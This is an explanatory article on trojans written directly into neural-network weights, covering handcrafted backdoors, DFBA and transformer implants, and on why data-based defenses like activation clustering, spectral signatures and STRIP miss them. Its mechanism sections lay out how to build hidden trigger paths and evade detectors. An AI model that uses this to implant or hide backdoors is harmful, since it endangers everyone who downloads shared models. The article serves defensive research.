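# Why backdoor defenses designed for poisoned training miss trojans implanted directly in a model's weights

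## Poisoned training, edited weights and the job of checking a model

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might read every sign correctly until someone puts a certain sticker on a stop sign, which it then reports as a speed limit. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces backdoor poisoning to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. Most later attacks also worked through the training data, and researchers designed most defenses for such attacks. But an attacker who has the finished model file can write a backdoor directly into the model's weights without touching the training data.

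### What a model file contains

A neural network is a chain of layers made up of neurons, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation.

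A neuron of this kind can act as a logical rule. If it has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, both weights are 1 and the bias is −1, its activation is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). This is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes "and". Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, build "or" and "not" from single neurons in the same way. Combinations of these neurons can express any logical condition, including "if the trigger is present, choose this class".

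The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. The model file stores all the weights and biases. Large language models have billions of weights, and even a toy network can have thousands. The network that Hong and colleagues use for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons and ten outputs, which makes 784 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 25,408 weights.

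Training sets these numbers. It starts with random weights and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser then shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already-trained model, usually with less data. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every training example, no gradient flows through it and fine-tuning leaves its weights unchanged, which matters for backdoors.

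### Triggers and how to measure a backdoor

For images, the usual way to write a triggered input is

x' = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Here x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern and m is a mask the same size as the image. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the trigger's pixel replaces it where m is 1. For a 4 × 4 checkerboard in the lower right corner of an MNIST digit, m equals 1 at 16 of the 784 positions. Fractional values in the mask give a blended trigger, a faint pattern laid over the picture. The attacker wants the model to assign x' to a chosen target class whatever x shows. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack with a different goal, an "all-to-all" backdoor that makes a model classify each digit as the next one up.

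The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. In the MNIST experiments of Hong and colleagues, the clean network classified 97% of test digits correctly. After poisoned training with a small white square as the trigger, its clean accuracy was still 97% and its attack success rate was 100%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. Even a clean model has an attack success rate of about 10% on a balanced ten-class test set if the count includes images that already belong to the target class.

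Evaluating a defense requires both attack success rate and clean accuracy, because a defense can remove a backdoor by wrecking the model. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that about 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. Checks that return a verdict on a model need a different score, commonly the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the check rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5.

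Finding a patch that changes a model's answer does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. Clean networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to cause a mistake. Some networks learn accidental shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. This caused trouble in TrojAI, a trojan-detection research programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call false positives "a major issue" throughout the programme and say that many were ordinary misclassification errors.

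### Two routes to the same behaviour

In poisoned training, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training examples and relabels them as the target class. (In "clean-label" variants the labels stay correct, which usually means more poisoned examples.) Hong and colleagues poisoned 5–20% of the training set for their comparison models, and Abad and colleagues found 1% and 5% to be the most common rates in the literature. Ordinary training then finds weights that lower the loss on clean and poisoned examples together. This process, rather than the attacker, determines where in the network the association between trigger and class sits. Poisoning attacks therefore influence the model "only indirectly through data" (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026).

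Because of that indirectness, a poisoned model often responds to patterns that the attacker never chose, and its errors lean towards the target class. Hong and colleagues measured the first effect by reconstructing trigger-like patches from backdoored models and pasting them onto test images. In fully connected networks (where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer), the patches worked on 44–97% of images when the backdoor came from poisoned training, and on 13–19% when the researchers had edited it into the weights. The gap was smaller in convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. On photographs of house numbers, the patches worked on 44–47% of images for poisoned models and 20–23% for edited ones, and the gap almost vanished on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects. So poisoned training tends to leave such traces, but their strength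 depends on the network and the data.

An attacker who edits a model directly can set any weight in the finished model to any value, without needing an optimiser to fit poisoned examples. The edit can also be small. In one comparison in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), a direct edit changed 83,407 weights, or 0.75% of the model, whereas poisoned training changed about 11.18 million, practically all of them. The attacker can also test the edited file against known defenses and revise it before release. Concealment still isn't guaranteed, because a careless edit can ruin clean accuracy or leave a few weights so large that they stand out. The implanted trojans that appear most often below are the handcrafted backdoor of Hong and colleagues, which needs a few clean samples, and DFBA (Data Free Backdoor Attack), which needs none.

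Published labels do not always follow this distinction. NIST separates "backdoor poisoning" from "model poisoning", which it defines as an attempt to modify the trained model directly. Its example for a centrally trained model is TrojNN, which derives a trigger from a finished network and then retrains the network on data containing that trigger. Xu and colleagues also list TrojNN as a "parameter attack" that changes a model's parameters directly. Here it counts as poisoned training, because an optimiser still sets the weights. A defense that passed a test against "model manipulation" may therefore never have been tested on a model with edited weights.

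### What the person checking the model has to work with

Anyone who wants to use a model from a public repository has to decide whether to trust it. The largest repository, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that developers disclose less about data than about any other area. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune or re-package other people's models, and any of these intermediaries could have changed the weights.

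Hong and colleagues and Reese and colleagues both consider an attacker who takes a published model, inserts a backdoor and re-uploads it, perhaps under a similar name. As of January 2026, researchers had shown that this was possible, but it was not known to happen in practice. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. This is somewhat reassuring, but a scan can find only the kinds of backdoor that its detectors recognise.

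Attackers have already hidden malicious code in model files. The SafeTensors format partly solves this problem by blocking attacks that run code when a user loads the file. But as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, the format does not stop the model itself from behaving maliciously, because backdoored weights are still valid weights. Tampering with the architecture, meaning the layout of layers and functions, is easier to catch than tampering with the weights, because most models use well-known published designs and the vetter can look for deviations. Reese and colleagues therefore set such attacks aside and concentrated on backdoors in the weights.

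A vetter who has the model file can run the model on any input, read every activation, compute gradients and train the model further. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls someone in this position a "model recipient" with access to the parameters. Most defenses also need a small set of clean samples. Xu and colleagues, for instance, assume a clean set that is much smaller than the suspect model's training set and contains different examples. Sometimes the vetter also has a reference checkpoint, a copy of the original weights from a trusted source. If the suspect file is meant to be an exact copy, comparing checksums will show whether it has been changed. If someone has fine-tuned or compressed the model for legitimate reasons, many weights will differ, and the vetter has to work out which differences matter.

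The vetter lacks the training data, does not know the trigger and has no realistic chance of guessing it. Even if the vetter knew that the trigger was a 4 × 4 grey-scale patch in a particular corner, each of the 16 pixels could take 256 values, giving 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible patches. Many of these might set off the same backdoor, but in practice the vetter does not know the trigger's size, position or type either.

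### Which defenses are still available

Xu and colleagues sort detection methods by whether they examine a training dataset, a single input or a finished model. Abad and colleagues sort defenses by whether they run before, during or after training. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) treats checks on incoming inputs as a separate stage because they run while the model is in use. Together, these schemes show what someone checking a model can do.

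| What the defense examines | When it usually runs | What it needs | Can the vetter use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training dataset | Before training | The training data | No |
| Training process | During training | Control of the training run | No |
| Finished model | After training, before use | The weights or query access, often some clean samples | Yes |
| Single input | While the model is in use | The running model, often some clean samples | Yes, but not as a verdict before use |

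Obtaining the missing data would not help much against an implanted trojan. If the attacker edited the weights after training finished, the dataset contains no poisoned examples and the training run was not tampered with. Defenses applied to the data or during training therefore have nothing to detect, as Hong and colleagues note.

Most published defenses run after training, which is when a vetter checks a model. Abad and colleagues classify nearly 60% of the defenses they reviewed as post-training and 33% as in-training. But a defense that runs on a finished model can still depend on how that model was made. These papers most often test against BadNets and Blended, which both work by poisoning training, and the newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and designs around it, for only about 58% of the defenses.

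Each remaining check relies on an assumption about how the backdoor got into the model. Trigger inversion, which began with Neural Cleanse, relies on the backdoor responding to a pattern that an optimiser can find. Fine-pruning relies on the backdoor sitting in neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. A meta-classifier, which learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, relies on the suspect model resembling those examples. These assumptions are plausible for a model that learned its backdoor from poisoned data, but an attacker who edits the weights can try to break them.

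## How the implanted trojans used as test cases work

The handcrafted backdoor (NeurIPS 2022) and DFBA (NeurIPS 2024) each turn a few neurons into a path from the trigger's pixels to the target class's score. Without the trigger, the path contributes little or nothing, so the model classifies the image much as it did before the attack. The attacks differ in how they choose the neurons and how completely the path shuts off, so a check may detect one and miss the other.

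### The handcrafted backdoor

Trained networks usually have more neurons than they need. Hong and colleagues measured this by setting one neuron or filter at a time to zero and checking the model's accuracy on a small set of clean images. In a convolutional network, they could tamper with any one of about 90% of the filters and lose no more than 5% of accuracy. The attack builds its path from these dispensable neurons and filters.

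Some dispensable neurons react slightly to the trigger by chance. To find them, Hong and colleagues ran the same images through the model with and without the trigger and fitted a bell curve to each neuron's activations in each case. They define a neuron's separation as 1 minus the overlap of its two curves. At 0 the neuron reacts identically either way, and at 1 its activation alone is enough to tell whether the trigger is present. In an unedited model, even the best neurons' curves overlap a lot, so connecting these neurons directly to the target class would make the model misclassify many clean images. The attack therefore increases the difference from layer to layer until the chosen neurons, 3–10% of each fully connected layer, reach a separation of about 0.99. In convolutional layers, it also replaces a few filters with ones that contain the trigger's pattern, because a filter responds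 most strongly where the image matches it.

The attack then lowers the biases of the chosen neurons so that the ReLU turns most of their clean activations into zero. Hong and colleagues call this a guard bias and use it mainly to protect the path from later fine-tuning. They place the cut-off roughly one to three standard deviations above a neuron's average clean activation. If the activations followed a bell curve exactly, about 16% of clean images would still activate any one neuron with the cut-off at one standard deviation, and about 0.1% with it at three.

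The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most about three percentage points. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97% to 94% or 95%, depending on the trigger. Hong and colleagues needed only 50 to 250 clean samples. On CIFAR-10, 50 samples were enough for a 100% success rate, while poisoned training needed at least 1,000 poisoned images for a comparable rate. On a laptop, the edit took a few minutes for the smaller networks and about an hour for the face recogniser.

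These results have two limits. They leave out combinations of network and trigger that were incompatible or on which both the handcrafted attack and poisoned training failed, so 96% is the minimum among the cases that worked. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and the face recogniser, the researchers adjusted the trigger until it produced a strong reaction inside the network, instead of using a pattern fixed in advance, and then edited the later layers.

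### DFBA: one neuron per layer

DFBA, the work of Cao, Jia and colleagues, in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, needs no clean samples, because it picks its neurons almost at random and overwrites them. It takes one neuron from every layer except the output layer (in a convolutional network, one filter). The first neuron on the path acts as a switch, and its output is

s(x) = ReLU( Σ wₙ(xₙ − δₙ) + λ )

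The sum covers only the pixels where the trigger goes. Here xₙ is the value of pixel n in the image, δₙ is its value in the trigger, and wₙ is the switch's weight for it. The switch's weight for every other pixel is zero, so the rest of the image doesn't affect the switch. The constant λ is a small positive number, 0.1 by default.

The trigger pattern follows from the weights. Where a weight is positive, the trigger pixel takes the highest allowed value, and elsewhere it takes the lowest. Any departure from the trigger then lowers the sum, and no departure can raise it. The formula is therefore equivalent to

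s(x) = ReLU( λ − Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| )

In this form, λ is a tolerance. The switch is active only if the total mismatch between the image and the trigger, weighted pixel by pixel, is smaller than λ.

Take a trigger of four pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let the switch's weights be 0.6, −0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The trigger is then white, black, white, white. With λ = 0.1, the switch behaves as follows:

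| Patch in the image | Pixel values | Weighted mismatch | Switch output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Almost the trigger | 0.95, 0.05, 1, 1 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| First pixel a fifth darker | 0.8, 0, 1, 1 | 0.12 | 0 |
| All white | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All mid-grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

The all-white patch matches three of the four trigger pixels perfectly, but the switch stays at zero. The ReLU outputs exactly 0 for both a near match and a completely different patch, so its output doesn't indicate how close an image came to the trigger.

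An output of 0.1 is too small to change a classification, so the later neurons on the path amplify it. Each one takes input only from the previous neuron and multiplies it by a fixed factor. Cao and colleagues choose this factor so that the signal reaches 100 at the output. In a four-layer network the factor is 10, and the signal grows from 0.1 to 1, 10 and 100. The last step adds the signal to the target class's score and subtracts it from all the others, which outweighs the rest of the network's computation. If the switch is at zero, every later neuron on the path is also at zero.

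Deeper networks need a smaller factor. By the same rule, a network of about a hundred layers needs a factor of only 1.07, but a two-layer network needs a single weight of 1,000, far larger than ordinary weights.

### How often a clean image activates the path

DFBA's claim to stealth depends on clean images almost never matching the trigger by accident. Cao and colleagues derive a bound for images whose pixels are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1. If the trigger covers e pixels and none of the switch's weights is smaller than α in size, the probability p that such an image activates the switch satisfies

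p ≤ (2λ)ᵉ / (αᵉ e!)

For a 4 × 4 trigger with λ = 1 and α = 1, this bound is 2¹⁶/16!, or 3.13 × 10⁻⁹, about one image in 320 million. It overestimates the probability because it counts deviations above and below each trigger value, although trigger pixels are at the edge of the allowed range, so an image can deviate from them in only one direction. If every weight has size 1, the exact probability is 1/16!, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

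These figures don't apply directly to a real model. First-layer weights are often well below 1, and those in Cao and colleagues' example filter range from 0.1 to 0.9 in magnitude. Only the ratio of λ to α affects the bound, so a switch with λ = 0.1 and a smallest weight of 0.1 has the same bound as one where both are 1. A convolutional filter also slides across the whole image. A 4 × 4 patch fits into a 28 × 28 image in 625 places, which raises the bound for the whole image to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

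The assumption of uniform random pixels is further from reality. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and many images contain patches of solid black or white. If all the switch's weights happened to be positive, the trigger would be a plain white square, which is common in real pictures and practically absent from random noise. Hong and colleagues met this problem with the house-number photographs, some of which are already white in the lower right corner, so they used a blue square there instead of a white one. A jumble of black and white pixels has the opposite property and is probably rarer in photographs than in noise. The formula cannot settle how often real images activate the path, so Cao and colleagues counted:

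| Data and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Clean test images that activated the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.03% | 99.01% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 90.09% | 89.55% | 1 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.16% | 91.33% | 0 of 10,000 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB), ResNet-18 | 96.74% | 96.70% | 0 of 12,630 |
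| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.51% | 0 of 50,000 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 74.70% | 0 of 50,000 |

With the trigger added, every test image activated the path in every model, and the attack success rate was 100%. Only one clean image activated the path, and it came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A count of 0 in 50,000 cannot confirm a probability of one in hundreds of millions, but it does show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 6 in 100,000. At that rate, someone testing the model on ordinary images would still be unlikely to come across the backdoor.

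A larger λ makes the switch more tolerant, and beyond some point clean images begin to activate it. In tests on MNIST, this lowered clean accuracy because the model assigned those images to the target class.

### Equivalence to a model with neurons removed

The structure of DFBA leads to an exact result. Let f be the backdoored model, and let h be the same model with the path's neurons deleted. Cao and colleagues prove that

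if Σ |wₙ(xₙ − δₙ)| ≥ λ, then f(x) = h(x)

Under this condition the switch outputs zero, so every neuron on the path outputs zero, and deleting those neurons changes nothing. f and h therefore give the same class scores. Their gradients with respect to the input are also the same, except exactly on the boundary, because a small change to the image leaves the switch at zero. A check that uses only the outputs or input gradients of f on such images must therefore return the same verdict for f as for h, which contains no backdoor.

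The theorem applies only to inputs that leave the switch at zero. It does not cover inputs within λ of the trigger, which are the ones a defender searching for a trigger hopes to find.

The theorem also explains why the backdoored model loses accuracy. The model h is the original model without one working neuron per layer, so on clean images the backdoored model is exactly as accurate as the original would be after losing those neurons. The loss ranged from 0.02 percentage points on MNIST to almost 2.7 on ImageNet. Cao and colleagues suspect the loss was larger on ImageNet because the task is harder and a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to be useful. They ran all their experiments with one random seed, so the table does not show how much the loss varies with the choice of neurons. A vetter who knew the original model's published accuracy might notice a drop of 2.7 points, but fine-tuning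 or compression could cause a similar drop.

Cao and colleagues tested whether a patch this small could fool an unedited network equally well. They optimised a 2 × 2 patch to push as many images as possible into the target class. It succeeded on 9.84% of images, about the share a ten-class classifier would put in that class without a patch. DFBA succeeded on 100% with a trigger of the same size, so the weakness comes from the edit to the network.

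They also ran the handcrafted attack on the fully connected MNIST network. It reached a success rate of 94.59% and a clean accuracy of 95.29%, compared with 100% and 95.51% for DFBA. The handcrafted attack's success rate is slightly below the original minimum of 96%, but the result broadly confirms that the attack works when others run it.

### Other networks and a third design

DFBA depends on the layout of convolutional and fully connected networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and mixes information from all of them in every layer. When Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DF-LoGiT*, inserted DFBA into a vision transformer without redesigning it, clean accuracy fell from about 80% to 2.12% and the attack never succeeded. The mixing diluted the switch's signal before it reached the output, and the edit damaged the model's other computations. Shen and colleagues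 then designed a data-free implant for transformers, which stores the signal in a reserved position that the intermediate layers barely change. It succeeded on at least 99.85% of triggered images in three ImageNet models and reduced accuracy by 0.47 to 1.32 points. One version activates only when at least two of three trigger patches are present.

A third approach replaces a narrow strip of the network, often one channel wide, with a small network that the attacker has trained separately to give a large output for the trigger and almost none otherwise. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) needed to know only the target model's architecture, not its weights. Typical success rates were above 99%, but the loss of clean accuracy depended heavily on how much spare capacity the model had. The median loss was 0.24 points for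 the wide VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and 13.56 points for the compact MobileNet-V2 on ImageNet.

### Properties that affect the checks

An implant is hard to find by observing the model on clean data if that data does not activate the backdoor's neurons. In standard DFBA, the backdoor path is completely inactive for nearly every clean image, and in the handcrafted backdoor it is approximately inactive. But neurons that never activate can look suspicious, so attackers sometimes let them activate on clean images. Cao and colleagues describe a variant of DFBA in which clean images activate the path, but much more weakly than triggered images do. The equivalence theorem no longer holds for this variant. In the transformer implant of Shen and colleagues, the neurons that control the backdoor are among the most active in their layers on clean images. A defense's results against one version of an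 implant may therefore be little help in predicting its results against another.

The attacker can also choose the trigger's size. DFBA worked with a 2 × 2 trigger on MNIST and a 31 × 31 trigger on ImageNet, and in convolutional networks the trigger still works when the attacker moves it to another part of the image. Someone who poisons training data can also use a large trigger, but must retrain the model for each new choice. DFBA takes less than a second even without a graphics processor, so an attacker can try many sizes against a known defense. The attacker has less control over the trigger's appearance, because the signs of the switch's weights determine DFBA's pattern.

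Direct editing avoids the side effects of poisoned training, including a tendency for the model's errors to favor the target class. When Hong and colleagues made adversarial examples for ten poisoned and ten handcrafted models, only the poisoned ones showed this bias. The handcrafted models also resisted adversarial examples better. On CIFAR-10, a handcrafted convolutional network classified about 62% of them correctly, compared with 15% for a poisoned one. Someone vetting a model could mistake this resistance for a sign that the model is sound. But editing can leave its own traces. Standard DFBA sets many of the switch's weights to exactly zero. Cao and colleagues could disguise those zeros with small random values, but this weakened their theoretical guarantees.

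## Activation clustering and other checks that need triggered examples

Some of the earliest backdoor defenses look for the poisoned examples. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, both from 2018, search a training set for examples that carry a trigger. STRIP and BaDExpert instead examine the inputs a model receives in use. All four can work only when there are triggered examples to find, and someone vetting a model with an implanted trojan before deployment has none.

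### Activation clustering

Suppose an attacker adds stop signs with a sticker to a training set and labels them as speed limits. The trained model puts genuine speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs in the same class, but for different reasons. The genuine signs activate neurons that respond to speed limits, while the poisoned ones activate neurons that respond to stop signs and to the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores:

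1. Train a model on the untrusted dataset, run every training example through it and record the last hidden layer's activations.
2. Group the activations by class.
3. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between very long lists of numbers are a poor guide to similarity. Chen and colleagues use independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals in the data.
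4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean. The first test looks at cluster size. If an attacker poisoned 15% of a class, one cluster should hold about 15% of it. The second uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are and is close to 0 when they overlap. The third, which Chen and colleagues found the most reliable, trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. The new model mostly gives genuine examples their existing label, but it assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from.

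| Class | Cluster sizes when poisoned | Silhouette when poisoned | Cluster sizes when clean | Silhouette when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 85% / 15% | 0.21 | 47% / 53% | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 85% | 0.22 | 30% / 70% | 0.09 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 71% | 0.09 | 45% / 55% | 0.09 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 91% | 0.30 | 56% / 44% | 0.07 |

Relying on the silhouette score alone would have missed the poisoned warning signs, but the clustering worked well. With 10% of the MNIST data poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of examples into poisoned and clean. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the model learned. Chen and colleagues designed the method for an attacker who can alter training data but "cannot manipulate the training process or final model", which excludes implanted trojans.

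### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also expect a poisoned class to contain two groups, but they give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let R(x) be the list of activations that example x produces in a late layer, and let R̄ be the average of these lists over the class. The method finds the direction v along which the class varies most and computes

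τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

If the poisoned group lies far from the clean one, v points roughly from one to the other, and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender estimates the largest number of poisoned examples there could be, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the model from scratch. In the hardest case among the main results, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after the removal, but the attack success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining.

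Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups can be separated in this way if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart when 1% is. The method can work at shorter distances, but the guarantee covers fewer cases as poisoned examples become rarer, and at ε = 0 there is no second group to find.

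Newer versions still begin by training a model on the suspect dataset. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, tunes the method for models that process code.

### Why an implanted trojan leaves nothing to find

An implanted trojan leaves the training data clean. If the vetter obtained the full training set and ran it through a model with a standard DFBA backdoor, the backdoor's neuron in the last hidden layer would output zero for practically every example. A constant zero changes neither the distances between examples nor the direction in which they vary most, so both methods would give the same result as if the backdoor's neurons had been deleted. The handcrafted backdoor is only approximately inactive on clean examples, so the clusters might shift slightly, but none would be a group of triggered examples.

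Retraining from scratch on this clean dataset would remove the implant, but the vetter would then have trained a new model, which they hoped to avoid by downloading one.

The vetter could instead cluster their own clean samples, which requires no training data. Judging by the "clean" columns in the table, this should give two clusters of roughly similar size, or 30/70 at worst, with a low silhouette score. A DFBA model would produce the same result as its clean counterpart, so the result should not change the vetter's opinion of the model. An unlucky split could also raise a false alarm. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to validation images from models that nobody had poisoned, but which had accidental triggers. Sets of purely clean images often had silhouette scores at least as high as those of sets that included triggered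 images.

Adding triggered images to the clean samples would help only if the vetter already knew the trigger.

### Inapplicable and failed defenses

In a table comparing seven trojan detectors, Xu and colleagues mark activation clustering and spectral signatures as unable to detect "model manipulation" and the other five as able to. They inferred these two ratings from what the methods need, and left both out of their experiments on such attacks because the methods "cannot be applied". The attacks, including TrojNN, relied on retraining, not direct edits. The same reasoning applies to trojans implanted directly in weights, because in both cases the original training set contains no triggered examples.

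STRIP gets a tick in the same table, but Xu and colleagues call it inapplicable in their experiments. This is probably because they had adapted it to judge whole models by averaging its score over the training set. Unlike the original, that version needs poisoned training data.

A defense is inapplicable if it lacks something it needs, such as triggered examples, and has failed if it had everything it needed but still gave the wrong answer. Spectral signatures have also failed. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method could flag 135 of 800 images to find the 100 that were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none, though flagging at random would have found about 17. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), a BadNets attack on an ImageNet model still succeeded 83.3% of the time after this defense was applied.

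Researchers may be able to fix a method's failure by choosing another layer or threshold, but tuning can't supply missing triggered examples. A failure is evidence against a method, but a lack of triggered examples doesn't show how well the method would work with them. Such examples may become available once the model is in use, because the attacker has to submit the trigger to exploit the backdoor.

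### STRIP: blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check each incoming image by blending copies of it with other pictures. If someone blends a clean image of an 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0, the model's answers vary. If the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the answer tends to remain 7 whatever the other picture is. STRIP makes N blended copies, 100 in most of the tests, and computes the average entropy of the model's predictions:

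H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for copy n. H is 0 if the model is certain about every copy, and about 3.3 if it always spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. A low value is suspicious, and the defender sets the cut-off using clean images, usually so that 1% of them fall below it.

For one CIFAR-10 model, clean images scored 0.97 on average and the cut-off was 0.28, while none of 2,000 triggered images scored above 0.00000001. On MNIST, 1.85% of images with a square trigger escaped detection. Gao and colleagues created all these backdoors through poisoned training. Running STRIP on clean samples before deployment would reveal little, because the cut-off is set to flag about 1% of them whether or not the model has a backdoor.

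STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it is ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes. The trigger must also survive blending, which is doubtful for DFBA. The four-pixel trigger in the earlier example had the values 1, 0, 1, 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. Averaging it with a mid-grey patch gives 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, a weighted mismatch of 0.6. This exceeds the tolerance, so the switch stays off, the model treats the blended copy like any other image, and STRIP detects nothing unusual. If the defender adds the pixel values instead of averaging them, a black patch leaves the trigger intact and the backdoor activates. These are calculations from DFBA's formula, not experimental results, but they suggest that STRIP's success would depend on how the defender blends the images.

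Attackers can also target STRIP's score directly. Gao and colleagues trained a model to give random answers to blended triggered images, which hid the triggered images but gave clean ones an abnormally high entropy. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) fixed this by also training the model to keep the entropy of clean images near its original distribution, which lowered the attack success rate from 99.97% to 95.16%. The attack delivers its backdoor as a patch to the weights but finds that patch by retraining. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) builds the backdoor into the network's architecture instead, and STRIP flagged none of 20 triggered images.

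### BaDExpert: separating the backdoor from the rest of the model

In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) make two altered copies of the suspect model. They fine-tune the first gently on clean samples with deliberately wrong labels, by default about 2,000 for CIFAR-10. This copy loses its ability to classify ordinary images but usually keeps the backdoor, so they call it the backdoor expert. They fine-tune the second on correct labels, which preserves its ordinary abilities and tends to weaken the backdoor.

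The suspect model predicts a class for each input. The defender divides the second copy's confidence in that class by the backdoor expert's confidence and rejects the input if the ratio is low. For a clean image of a cat, the second copy assigns high confidence to "cat" and the expert assigns low confidence, so the ratio is high. For a triggered image, the expert assigns high confidence to the predicted class and the second copy often doesn't, so the ratio is often low. The method assumes that fine-tuning can erase the model's ordinary abilities without erasing the backdoor, but it assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like.

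Xie and colleagues tested it on one implanted trojan, the attack by Qi and colleagues that replaces a narrow strip of the network. They also ran STRIP and a version of activation clustering adapted to incoming inputs. The AUC here measures how well a method separates triggered inputs from clean ones, rather than backdoored models from clean ones.

| Check on CIFAR-10 | AUC | Attack success rate after filtering | Clean accuracy after filtering |
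|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| BaDExpert | 1.00 | 0.4% | 89.4% |
| Activation clustering on inputs | 0.996 | 0.5% | 90.3% |
| STRIP | 0.548 | 88.1% | 81.3% |

Activation clustering cannot find this implant from clean data because it needs triggered examples. Given those, it detected the implant almost perfectly. STRIP did little better than guessing even with triggered inputs, but this weakness isn't specific to implants. Xie and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.991 for STRIP against BadNets on CIFAR-10, but *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports that on ImageNet, BadNets still succeeded 95.0% of the time with STRIP in place.

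BaDExpert also worked on ImageNet, where it cut the same implant's success rate from 100% to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points. One implant is still weak evidence, particularly since its attacker trains the replacement strip instead of setting each weight by hand. The method should work against standard DFBA in principle. Fine-tuning leaves DFBA's silent neurons unchanged, so the backdoor would survive in both copies. Both would be confident about a triggered image, giving a ratio near 1, while clean images would usually score much higher. The second copy would then not help catch the trigger, so detection would depend on the backdoor expert.

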